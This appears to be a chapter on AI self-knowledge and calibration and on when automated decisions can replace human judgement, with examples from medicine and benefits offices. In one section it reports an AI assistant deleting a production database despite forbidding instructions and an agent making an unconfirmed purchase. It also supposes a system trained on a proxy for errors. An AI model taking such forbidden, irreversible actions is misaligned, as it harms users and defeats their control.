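The office's audit of System A works only if the staff who grade the sample notice the errors, and staff make mistakes too. People's judgement of their own decisions can be assessed for calibration and discrimination, just as a system's can.

### How well people judge their own decisions

Weather forecasters are the classic example of well-calibrated people. Forecasters at the US National Weather Service have given the chance of rain as a percentage since 1965. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) compared such forecasts with the weather that followed and found that it rained about as often as the forecasters had said it would. They could consult statistical forecasts, so the result does not reflect their judgement alone.

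In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (2013), Meyer, Payne and colleagues found much worse calibration among doctors. They gave 118 general physicians in the United States four written cases, two easier and two harder. Each case unfolded in four stages, from the patient's history to the results of specialised tests. At each stage, the doctors gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10.

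| Cases | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| Harder | 5.8% | 6.4 |

Accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points between the easier and the harder cases, but confidence fell by less than one point out of ten. If we read the ratings as probabilities, the doctors were overconfident by 17 points on the easier cases and by 58 on the harder ones. More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests, so misplaced confidence could keep a doctor from discovering a wrong diagnosis. But four cases are too few to represent ordinary practice, and group averages do not show how well any one doctor's confidence distinguished right diagnoses from wrong ones.

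Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, offer an explanation for such differences between professions. Kahneman was known for documenting the errors of intuition, and Klein for studying firefighters and nurses who used it well. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions:

1. The environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen.
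2. The expert has had long practice, with quick and clear feedback, in which to learn those cues.

Rain forecasting meets both conditions, but picking individual shares fails the first, no matter how long someone has done it. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is poor evidence that the conditions hold, so an employer should examine the expert's environment and record instead of asking how sure they are. An expert may be skilled at one part of a job but not another, without noticing where the skill ends. Yax and colleagues found a similar limit in small language models, which learned to recognise their consistent errors only on subjects where they had seen graded examples.

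People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth describes a doctor in the early twentieth century who predicted which patients would develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. He was often right because he infected them by not washing his hands between patients.

In medicine, the quality of feedback varies by specialty. Kahneman pointed out in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that anaesthetists soon see the effects of what they do, while radiologists learn little about the diseases they miss. The feedback a benefits clerk gets is somewhere in between. Appeals mostly expose wrong refusals, so the clerk has more chance to learn when to doubt a refusal than when to doubt a payment.

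### When a less accurate AI helps more

Suppose a clerk works with one of the example systems and, on each claim, follows either their own decision or the system's, whichever is more likely to be right. The clerk's own decisions are right 75% of the time on every kind of claim. Each claim has several possible outcomes, so knowing that the system is wrong does not reveal the right answer. System E, a new example, is only 70% accurate, but its confidence perfectly separates its right decisions from its wrong ones.

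| System | Claims on which the clerk follows it | Right | Claims the clerk decides | Right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 570 | 400 | 300 | 870 |
| B | 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| C, recalibrated | 800 | 800 | 200 | 150 | 950 |
| E | 700 | 700 | 300 | 225 | 925 |

System E is less accurate than System A but more helpful to the clerk. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this an inversion and derive a formula for when it happens. Let θ be the AI's accuracy and h the person's chance of being right, which is the same on every case. The AI's confidence, expressed in log-odds, follows one bell curve for its right decisions and another, with the same spread but a lower mean, for its wrong ones. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is d. If Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal curve to the left of x, then

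AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

The person follows the AI when its confidence implies a chance of being right of at least h, and otherwise relies on their own judgement. Their joint accuracy is

θ × [1 − Φ(r)] + h × [θ × Φ(r) + (1 − θ) × Φ(r + d)]

where r = (log-odds of h − log-odds of θ) ÷ d − d/2. The first term counts the cases in which the AI is right and confident enough to follow. The second counts the cases the person decides, of which a share h are right.

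To test the idea, Li and Steyvers showed 110 people three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. Participants answered, rated their confidence, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their minds. Each person did this 100 times with one of five simulated AIs. Participants were right 55% of the time before they saw the advice, so the predictions in the table use h = 0.55 in the formula.

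| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | Predicted joint accuracy | Participants' accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was right no more often than the participants, but it helped them more than any of the first three did, and the differences were statistically significant. Participants mostly did a little worse than predicted by the formula, which assumes that people make the best possible use of the AI's confidence.

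Most real systems have an AUROC far below 0.99. The most accurate agents in Princeton's GAIA tests averaged 0.70. With an AI at 0.76, the participants gained only two percentage points compared with using an AI whose confidence was uninformative. The formula predicts a larger benefit. For a person who is right 55% of the time, it predicts that a 58% accurate AI with an AUROC of 0.76 is about as helpful as a 66% accurate one with an AUROC of 0.5. Participants also saw the correct answer after every animation, so they could learn how far to trust the AI's confidence. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback.

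The formula assumes that the person does equally well whether or not the AI is uncertain. If the clerk were right on only half of the claims that System C gets wrong, their joint total would fall from 950 to 900. Inversions also disappear if the person is no better than chance, because it is then best to always follow the AI, so only the AI's accuracy matters.

*The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a companion paper by Li and Steyvers, used a statistical rule, instead of a person, to choose between people's labels for distorted photographs and those of 20 image classifiers. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.92 with the actual joint accuracy. Joint accuracy also rose when people were better at telling their correct labels from their incorrect ones, so a team also benefits from a supervisor who knows which of their own decisions to doubt.

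### When the combination does worse

Outside such models, people and AI often fail to combine their strengths. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two working alone.

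The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, the combination performed worse than the AI by 0.54. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, tended to show gains.

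Showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference in this analysis. This does not contradict Li and Steyvers, who varied how well the AI's confidence separated right decisions from wrong ones, not whether people saw it. Displaying System B's constant 0.80, for example, would not help anyone tell its right decisions from its wrong ones.

The experiments all predate the models of 2026. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and those are the kind of tasks where the combinations did worse. For example, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors who diagnosed written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. This was the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that the review found, and written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, such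 as getting the history from the patient.

People can also follow an AI too readily. Sánchez describes a mammography experiment in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In a colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so other changes could explain the fall. But if doctors did lose skill, they would be less able to review the cases an AI defers to them.

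Pairs of people have the same difficulty. *Metacognitive sensitivity* (Lee, Pruitt and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments in which two people looked for the odd one out among faint patterns and settled disagreements by talking. Pairs of similar ability benefited from sharing how confident they were, but when one member was much better, the pair did worse than that member would have done alone. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI should report its past accuracy and how well its confidence separates its correct decisions from its incorrect ones, along with its confidence in each case, so that people know how much weight to give it.

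### Breast screening in Sweden

An organisation can avoid some of these problems by fixing in advance who handles which cases. The MASAI trial tested such a rule in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The score determined only how many radiologists read each examination, and a radiologist always made the final decision.

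The threshold did not come from weighing the cost of an error against that of a review, as Chow's rule would require. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain that the software's scores are meant to divide examinations into ten groups of roughly equal size. In earlier studies, 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening had a score of 10. The first 40,000 women in the AI group had these results, leaving out 306 whose images the software could not score:

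| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

A score of 10 does not mean that cancer is likely, since the radiologists found it in only one in 14 of these women. The rule only requires the scores to rank examinations by risk, which they do well.

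Errors show up mainly as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, usually after a woman notices symptoms. Sánchez reports final results from about 106,000 women, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That is about 82 and 93 women, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI, and the data rule out an increase of more than 18%. The results do not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

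Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the number of readings by 44%. Screening cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. The benefit also may not come from the threshold, because radiologists in the AI group could see the risk scores and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

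Some interval cancers were not visible at the previous screening, but Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had already shown highly suspicious signs. The software has trouble with the same cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of past screenings, compared the trial's version of the software with a newer one. The update raised the share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%.

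The results also suggest that if AI alone had assessed the examinations with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists would have had about two thirds less to read, and screening would have missed 6 of the 244 cancers it found. Nobody tested that policy in the trial. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that software from the company Vara received European certification in September 2026 to report normal mammograms without a radiologist.

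### A threshold learned from doctors' errors

A threshold on the AI's score alone ignores how well the doctor does on the cases they receive. CoDoC, a research system from Google, takes this into account. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. It works alongside an existing diagnostic AI and never looks at the images itself:

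1. Collect past cases with the AI's score, the doctors' decision and the diagnosis that later proved correct.
2. Estimate, for each level of the score, whether the AI or the doctors were more often right.
3. In new cases, accept the AI's decision at the levels where it did better, and pass the rest to the doctors.

This resembles the rule in Li and Steyvers's model, but CoDoC measures the doctors' accuracy at each score instead of assuming it is constant. If doctors also struggle with the cases the AI is unsure about, CoDoC can learn to pass them fewer of those cases.

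On stored mammograms from the United Kingdom, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers with arbitration, missed cancers at the same rate and cut the doctors' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% for three of the five commercial AI systems tested, again without missing more disease. Some of the AI systems' scores therefore did not contain enough information to improve on the existing options.

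CoDoC's evaluation used past cases with known diagnoses, so the researchers could count the missed cancers, and none of the errors reached a patient. In a working clinic, nobody would read the cases that the AI decided alone, and the clinic would discover a missed cancer only at a later screening or through symptoms. The clinic would also have to repeat the comparison whenever the AI or the doctors changed, because the threshold depends on both.

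### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

Some software writes the final report on chest X-rays it classifies as normal and leaves the others to radiologists. Its makers set the threshold to catch nearly every abnormal X-ray. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which software caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28% to 67% of the normal ones as normal.

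Oxipit's ChestLink was the first such product to receive European certification. Oxipit summarises a Finnish study of 9,579 X-rays in which ChestLink flagged 99.8% of the abnormal ones and cleared 36.4% of the normal ones. Those rates imply about 1,700 automatic reports, about ten of them wrong. Oxipit says the software missed no critical findings. The company also describes a clinic that already uses the automatic reports, but it is not a neutral source on how well they work.

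How much work such software saves depends on the threshold and the patients. In a Danish study of 1,529 X-rays, it could have correctly reported 7.8% as normal, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. Danish radiologist Plesner told the radiological society RSNA that in a later study the software could have reported more than 20%, with fewer clinically relevant errors than the current standard. Radiologists also miss things, so the software's error rate should be compared with theirs.

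Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, tested a different product for a year at five hospital sites in the United Kingdom. This was a silent trial, meaning the software's output did not affect patients' care. The software classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal. Experts then reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the radiologists' reports. They discarded 412 in which a program had misread the radiologist's report, another example of errors in the answer key, and found 31 clinically significant misses among the rest.

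Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 X-rays, which shows how much harm the system would do overall. A patient deciding how far to trust a "normal" report would want the error rate among the X-rays the software cleared, which is 31 in 12,422, or about one in 400.

The researchers found these errors because radiologists had read every X-ray. Nash and colleagues warn that automatic reporting would remove this check, and that staff rarely report faults in medical devices. They propose that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software clears. With one error in every 400 cleared X-rays, an audit would need about 1,200 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one error, and the radiologist would still have to spot it. Doctors could also ask for a radiologist's opinion when a normal report does not fit the patient, as with a lifelong smoker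 who has a cough and weight loss.

According to Nash and colleagues, automatic reporting remains illegal in the United Kingdom because the rules on medical radiation require a person to sign off each report.

### Decisions without a confidence threshold

Transpara, CoDoC and the chest X-ray software all use a score for each case to decide who reads it. The score estimates the risk of disease, and a very low score also serves as a measure of confidence that the image is normal. As with the benefits office's risk targets, the score has to rank cases well but does not have to be a calibrated probability.

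An automatic test for diabetic eye disease relies only on its measured average performance. It gives a positive or negative result for every patient whose photographs are clear enough, with no separate route for doubtful cases. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which the test detected 87.2% of those with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it, with no specialist checking the results at the time. Both rates met targets that the researchers had agreed in advance for US approval.

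The test therefore misses about one in eight people who have the disease, and a negative result doesn't show which patients they are. Eye specialists see the patients who test positive and can correct false alarms. Patients who test negative have to rely on the next yearly test, which may catch the disease before it does much damage if they come back for it.

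## Is this ability a precondition for replacing human judgement?

The automatic test for diabetic eye disease does a specialist's job without showing which of its results are wrong. Some people would say that no system should replace a person until it can recognise its own errors. A practical argument for this view is that errors nobody notices can do harm. A philosophical one is that a system isn't judging at all if it doesn't understand that it may be wrong.

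### The practical argument

The practical argument has four premises:

1. Every system makes some errors.
2. People notice many of the cases in which their own decision is doubtful.
3. Once a system has replaced a person, only the system can flag its errors.
4. Errors that nobody flags cost more than automation saves.

If all four are true, a system must be able to recognise its errors before it replaces anyone.

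Rabanser and colleagues come close to this position. They recommend requiring more reliability from agents with more autonomy, and they count an agent's ability to predict its own failures as part of its reliability. Drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, they also prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that "fails rarely but unpredictably". Coding assistants have spread despite their mistakes because people review their work, but an unattended customer-service agent has no such safeguard. An organisation could therefore require minimum levels of consistency and predictability before an agent leaves the trial stage.

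Lee and colleagues make the narrower claim that an AI's confidence helps a person and an AI decide together only if it separates correct judgements from incorrect ones. This claim does not cover what an AI needs when it decides alone.

Nobody seriously disputes that every system errs. The rest of the argument is weaker.

### Formulas against clinicians

Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did as well as the clinicians or better. A typical formula added up a few weighted facts and included no way to identify which predictions were likely to be wrong.

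*Clinical versus actuarial judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a rule that Lewis Goldberg devised for telling psychosis from neurosis with a personality questionnaire. The rule adds three of the patient's scores, subtracts two others and diagnoses psychosis if the result is 45 or more. On 861 new patients, it was right 70% of the time. The 29 human judges averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%. When judges could see the rule's answer and overrule it, they improved, but each would still have done better by always following the rule.

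The judges were free to doubt their own diagnoses and the rule's. If they had been good at recognising doubtful cases, they could have corrected some of the rule's errors and beaten it. People notice some of their doubtful cases but can miss many others, like the physicians whose confidence barely fell on harder cases.

Mechanical methods like Goldberg's rule have also done well in other studies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of studies on human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical methods were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinicians were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the remaining studies neither had a large advantage, so the choice could be based on cost.

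Meehl himself gave the best-known example in the clinicians' favour. A formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict that he stays at home, and will probably be right. The formula can't correct for this because it has no input for broken legs. System A had the same problem in April, when the savings limit changed but its inputs did not.

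Dawes, Faust and Meehl accept that such cases exist, but they argue that clinicians think they see them too often. In a choice between two options, overruling a formula helps only when the formula is wrong, so a clinician improves on the formula only if more than half of the overruled predictions were errors. If the formula is 80% accurate, overruling it at random would correct an error only one time in five. A broken leg is easily strong enough evidence to justify overruling the formula, but a vague feeling that a patient is unusual may not be.

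Grove and colleagues compared only ways of combining data, not ways of collecting it. When a formula uses a clinician's ratings from an interview, a person still has to meet the patient and might notice something the formula leaves out, such as a broken leg. A method with high average accuracy can also fail disastrously in rare cases. Still, these studies show that a method that can't tell its correct decisions from its incorrect ones can do a job as well as people who have some ability to do so.

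### Errors that somebody else finds

Other people and programs can flag a system's errors after it has replaced a person. A proof checker rejects faulty proofs no matter how confident the system that wrote them is. Staff can audit a random sample of claims, and the people affected can complain.

Suppose System B decides all 1,000 claims, wrongly refuses 100 and wrongly pays another 100. If 80 of the wrongly refused claimants and 60 of the rightly refused ones appeal, a clerk can correct 80 errors by rereading 140 files. B's confidence is the same on every claim, so it did not help find these errors. But appeals do not correct any of the 100 wrong payments, and the 20 wrongly refused claimants who did not appeal may be the ones least able to do so.

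The office may also know which kinds of claims a system gets wrong more often, even if the system's confidence does not reflect this. In the earlier example, B was right on 90% of the 600 claims from employees and 65% of the 400 claims from self-employed people. The office could leave the employees' claims to B and give the others to clerks. This is selective prediction based on the office's records instead of the system's confidence.

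Such checks have to happen before any action that can't be reversed. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant made by the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and Operator, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The office can reverse a refusal on appeal, but nobody can undo a deletion without a backup. The safeguard need not involve self-knowledge, since whoever deploys the AI can withhold permission to delete databases.

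Outside checks can fail too, for example when a second system makes the same errors as the first or an auditor has not heard of a new rule. A system that recognised its own errors would make these checks cheaper and more effective. Still, most organisations have ways to flag errors that don't depend on the system itself.

### When wholesale replacement pays

Whether unflagged errors cost more than automation saves is a matter of arithmetic. Let L be the cost of an error and r the cost of having a person decide a case. If the system's error rate is e and the person's is h, replacing people on every case pays when

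e × L < r + h × L

The left side is the average cost of the system's errors, and the right side is the cost of the person's time plus their errors. The system's own running cost is small enough to ignore here. If e is greater than h, replacement breaks even at an error cost of

L = r ÷ (e − h)

If e is no greater than h, replacement pays however much an error costs. The system's confidence does not appear in either formula.

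The table shows this applied to 1,000 claims, with r = 1. System A decides the claims above the threshold that minimises loss and passes the rest to people.

| Who decides | Error costs 4, people never err | Error costs 4, people err 5% of the time | Error costs 10, people never err | Error costs 10, people err 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| System B | 800 | 800 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
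| System A and people | 520 | 600 | 700 | 900 |

At an error cost of 4, System B makes 200 errors that cost 800, less than the 1,000 that people who made no errors would cost. So the office can save money by replacing people with B, even though B's confidence doesn't separate its correct decisions from its incorrect ones. System A's threshold is 0.75, so it decides the 600 claims where its confidence is 0.95 and leaves the other 400 to people. Its 30 errors cost 120 and the people cost 400, for a total of 520. A's ability to separate its decisions therefore saves the office another 280.

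If people never err, replacing them entirely with B breaks even at an error cost of 5. If they err 5% of the time, the break-even point rises to 1 ÷ (0.20 − 0.05), or about 6.7. Human errors also make deferring more expensive, so A's confidence threshold at an error cost of 4 falls to 0.70. The 200 claims on which A's confidence is exactly 0.70 then cost the same whether A or a person decides them.

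When an error costs 10, system B is more expensive than people, even counting the people's own mistakes. System A can still handle 600 of the claims. The practical argument has some force here, because an office whose error cost is above the break-even point needs a way to pick out the safe claims, a way to catch errors afterwards or a more accurate system. Self-knowledge is a good way to pick out safe claims, but the office could sometimes use its own records instead.

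Greater accuracy can be worth more than the ability to tell correct decisions from incorrect ones. Suppose B's accuracy rises to 95%, and it gives every decision a confidence of 0.95. Its 50 errors would cost 200 if each cost 4, compared with 520 for System A with faultless people. B would stay cheaper until each error cost 20, when both options would cost 1,000. So a system that fails rarely but unpredictably can be the better choice, contrary to the general preference that Rabanser and colleagues take from safety engineering. Their preference is more persuasive if some errors are far worse than others.

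The original B's error rate must also stay near 20%. At an error cost of 4, a rise to 25% would eliminate the saving over faultless people, and B's confidence might stay at 0.80 throughout. An audit of 200 claims would cost 200, as much as B saves on 1,000 claims, and an alarm set at 50 errors would still detect such a rise only about half the time. But the number of claims that need auditing barely depends on how many the office handles. An office with 20,000 claims a month would save 4,000 and could afford to audit 1,000 claims, enough to detect the rise nearly every time.

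Complete replacement would also make self-knowledge less useful. The savings in the table depend on System A passing doubtful claims to clerks, and without clerks the office can't get its total down to 520. Low confidence could still lead to a request for another document or a slower check by a second system.

### Does judging require the idea of error?

The philosophical argument is about what judging is, so costs do not affect it. *Thought and Talk* (Davidson, 1975) discusses Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a squirrel through a wood and barks at the wrong tree. Davidson doubted that a creature without language could believe the squirrel is up that tree, though it seems natural to say that the dog does. According to *Awareness of belief*, he thought that merely having a belief requires understanding that it may be false.

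If judging a claim involves forming a belief about it, one can argue that a system with no idea that its answer could be false does not believe the answer. On this argument, the system has only produced the output a judge would have produced and hasn't judged the claim, however often it is right.

Roskies, in *Davidson's Master Argument*, asks what this understanding involves. On a demanding reading, a believer must be able to attribute false beliefs to others. Most developmental psychologists think children cannot do this until about age four. Yet two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be odd to deny that they believe what they say.

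On the least demanding reading, a believer needs only some grasp that the world can differ from how they take it to be. Davidson treated surprise as a sign of this grasp. In an experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn, five-month-old infants saw a toy go behind a screen and then a second toy join it. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys react similarly when something violates their expectations. Roskies concludes, contrary to Davidson, that this minimal grasp does not require language.

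Her argument addresses the link between thought and language, but it also helps a functionalist reply on behalf of AI. Functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning its causes and effects. On this view, doubt is a state that tends to arise when a decision is likely to be wrong and that leads to checking, withholding or revising the decision. If an infant can register a mismatch between expectation and reality by looking longer, a program might do so by comparing its predictions with what happens and adjusting them. System A with a threshold plays part of the role of doubt, since its confidence is lower for claims it is likely to get wrong and those claims go to a clerk.

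A defender of Davidson can answer that registering a difference does not amount to understanding that something is false. *Awareness of belief* gives the example of Tom, who thinks it isn't raining and knows that Molly thinks it is. Philosophers disagree about whether Tom could be aware of both beliefs without being able to understand that one of them is false. A program can detect variation by asking a chatbot the same question ten times and counting the conflicting answers. No step in the program treats any answer as false, but the count is still useful to a supervisor.

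The argument has a larger gap. Even if Davidson is right, understanding that one may be wrong is different from being able to tell when one is wrong. The overconfident physicians surely understood that a diagnosis can be mistaken, but this did little to lower their confidence on the hard cases. Conversely, System A's confidence could separate right decisions from wrong ones even if A had no concept of error. Davidson's argument could therefore show at most that a judge needs that concept, not that it must be able to find its own errors.

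### Reckoning and judgment

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith thinks judgment requires more than an idea of error. *Reckoning and Judgment*, which summarizes his case in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), distinguishes two kinds of intelligence. Reckoning is the calculation at which computers excel. Judgment is dispassionate, deliberative thought that is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. Smith argues that AI will produce world-changing reckoning systems, but that nothing in AI as people then conceived of it comes close to judgment.

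AI has advanced enormously since 2019, but its successes don't settle the matter. Smith expected great feats of reckoning, and he could count even the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, as one of them. A better confidence score would not satisfy him either, because a system can estimate its chance of error accurately without caring whether it is right.

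A review essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023), replies that Smith's conception of judgment is highly idealised. It may be a suitable standard for intelligence, but its implications for when to use AI are less clear than Smith suggests. A clerk who checks an income against a limit may not be exercising judgment in Smith's sense, in which case a system that takes over the task does not need it either. The essay also points out that people worried about calculation displacing judgment long before AI.

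"Replacing human judgement" can mean doing the work that judgement used to do, or having the capacity to judge. Goldberg's rule could do the work of a clinician's judgement without having the capacity to judge. The practical argument is about doing the work, so conclusions about the nature of judgement do not support it directly.

Smith's standard matters more where there is no agreed right answer, such as when the council decides whom its hardship fund should favour. Residents may want somebody to make that choice responsibly and answer for it. They could object to a system making it even if the system were never wrong about the facts.

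### The archer who picks her shots

Sosa's comparison of a hunter with a competition archer suggests another version of the argument. The hunter, unlike the competition archer, can choose her shots, and *Knowing Full Well* (2011) uses this freedom to rank successes. A shot is "apt" if it hits the target through the archer's skill. It is "fully apt" if it also succeeds because she assessed her chances competently. To know something "full well", a person must form the belief in the same way, with a competent assessment of the risk of being wrong.

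The drunken hunter's successful shot in a storm is apt but not fully apt, because taking it was a bad choice. System B is like an archer who shoots at everything, so its correct decisions may be due to skill, but never to its choice of which claims to decide. System A with a threshold is closer to full aptness, because it gets 95% of the claims it acts on right partly by leaving the doubtful ones alone.

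A threshold may or may not count as an assessment of risk. In a review of Sosa's book, the philosopher Adam Morton complains that Sosa does not specify whether a mechanism that selects ways of forming beliefs would count. Morton notes that people, too, balance seeking truths against avoiding falsehoods largely unconsciously. In the article behind the book, Sosa allows the assessment to be implicit, which gives a functionalist some room to include machines. But he is reluctant to call a puppet or a bridge an agent, even though each can perform well or badly. In the benefits office, the staff chose the threshold, so they deserve some of the credit for choosing the shots.

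Sosa's ranking doesn't make full aptness a condition of doing a job. He separates the quality of a shot from its value to anyone. If someone fires at an attacker's head in self-defence but hits the shoulder and stops the attack, the shot is bad but worth more than a perfect one at a circle drawn in the sand. The benefits office likewise needs correct decisions more than admirable ones, so it could reasonably prefer the 95% accurate version of System B to a system that chose its claims well but got fewer of them right.

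A system that must decide every claim is also more like the competitor, whom nobody faults for failing to select shots. But it would be reasonable to fault the office for putting a system in that position when errors would be too serious.

### When the ability is not enough

A system that recognised all its errors could still be a bad replacement for a person. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals its user did not intend. They therefore treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for deployment.

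Suppose a contractor trains a system to refuse claims and grades each refusal as correct if the claimant does not appeal within three months. The system's confidence could be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 1, but it would measure how likely the claimant is not to appeal, and some people who don't appeal are entitled to the money. Before testing whether a system can recognise its errors, the office has to check that the definition of an error used to train the system matches its own.

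Somebody also has to answer for the decisions. An office may use a confidence of 0.45 to send a claim to a clerk, but people still have to explain refusals to claimants and pay any compensation. Rabanser and colleagues cite a British Columbia tribunal ruling, reported in 2024, which confirmed that companies remain liable for information their chatbots give. An office would be equally responsible for errors made by System A or System B. With System A, it could easily name the clerk who decided a deferred claim, but nobody would have looked at the 600 claims the system decided alone, so the office would have to settle in advance who answers for those.

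Rare catastrophic errors are even harder to handle, because an average can hide them. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score by multiplying the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for the worst. An agent therefore scores 0.99 whether it commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks or the worst kind in 1%. For this reason, the researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it separately.

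The same problem affects the office's calculation. Suppose one in 10,000 decisions by either system causes a disaster that costs 10,000, perhaps by exposing every claimant's records. This adds an average of 1 to the cost of each automated decision. If an ordinary error still costs 4 and having faultless people make every decision costs 1,000, System B's total rises from 800 to 1,800 and System A's from 520 to 1,120. Both systems now cost more than using people.

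If A's confidence were low on the disastrous decisions, they would go to a clerk and the problem would disappear. But the office would find it hard to check this. A trial of 1,000 claims has about a 90% chance of containing no disaster, and the office would need about 30,000 claims without one to be 95% sure that the rate was below one in 10,000. The office would also need a much higher confidence threshold. If a mistake on a particular decision could cost 10,000, a faultless review would be worth paying 1 for unless the system's confidence was at least 0.9999.

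Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, a rate that no ordinary trial could confirm. An office that can't measure a risk can still limit the damage, for example by giving the system access to one claimant's records at a time and requiring a second signature on large payments. Both limits would work equally well for System A and System B.
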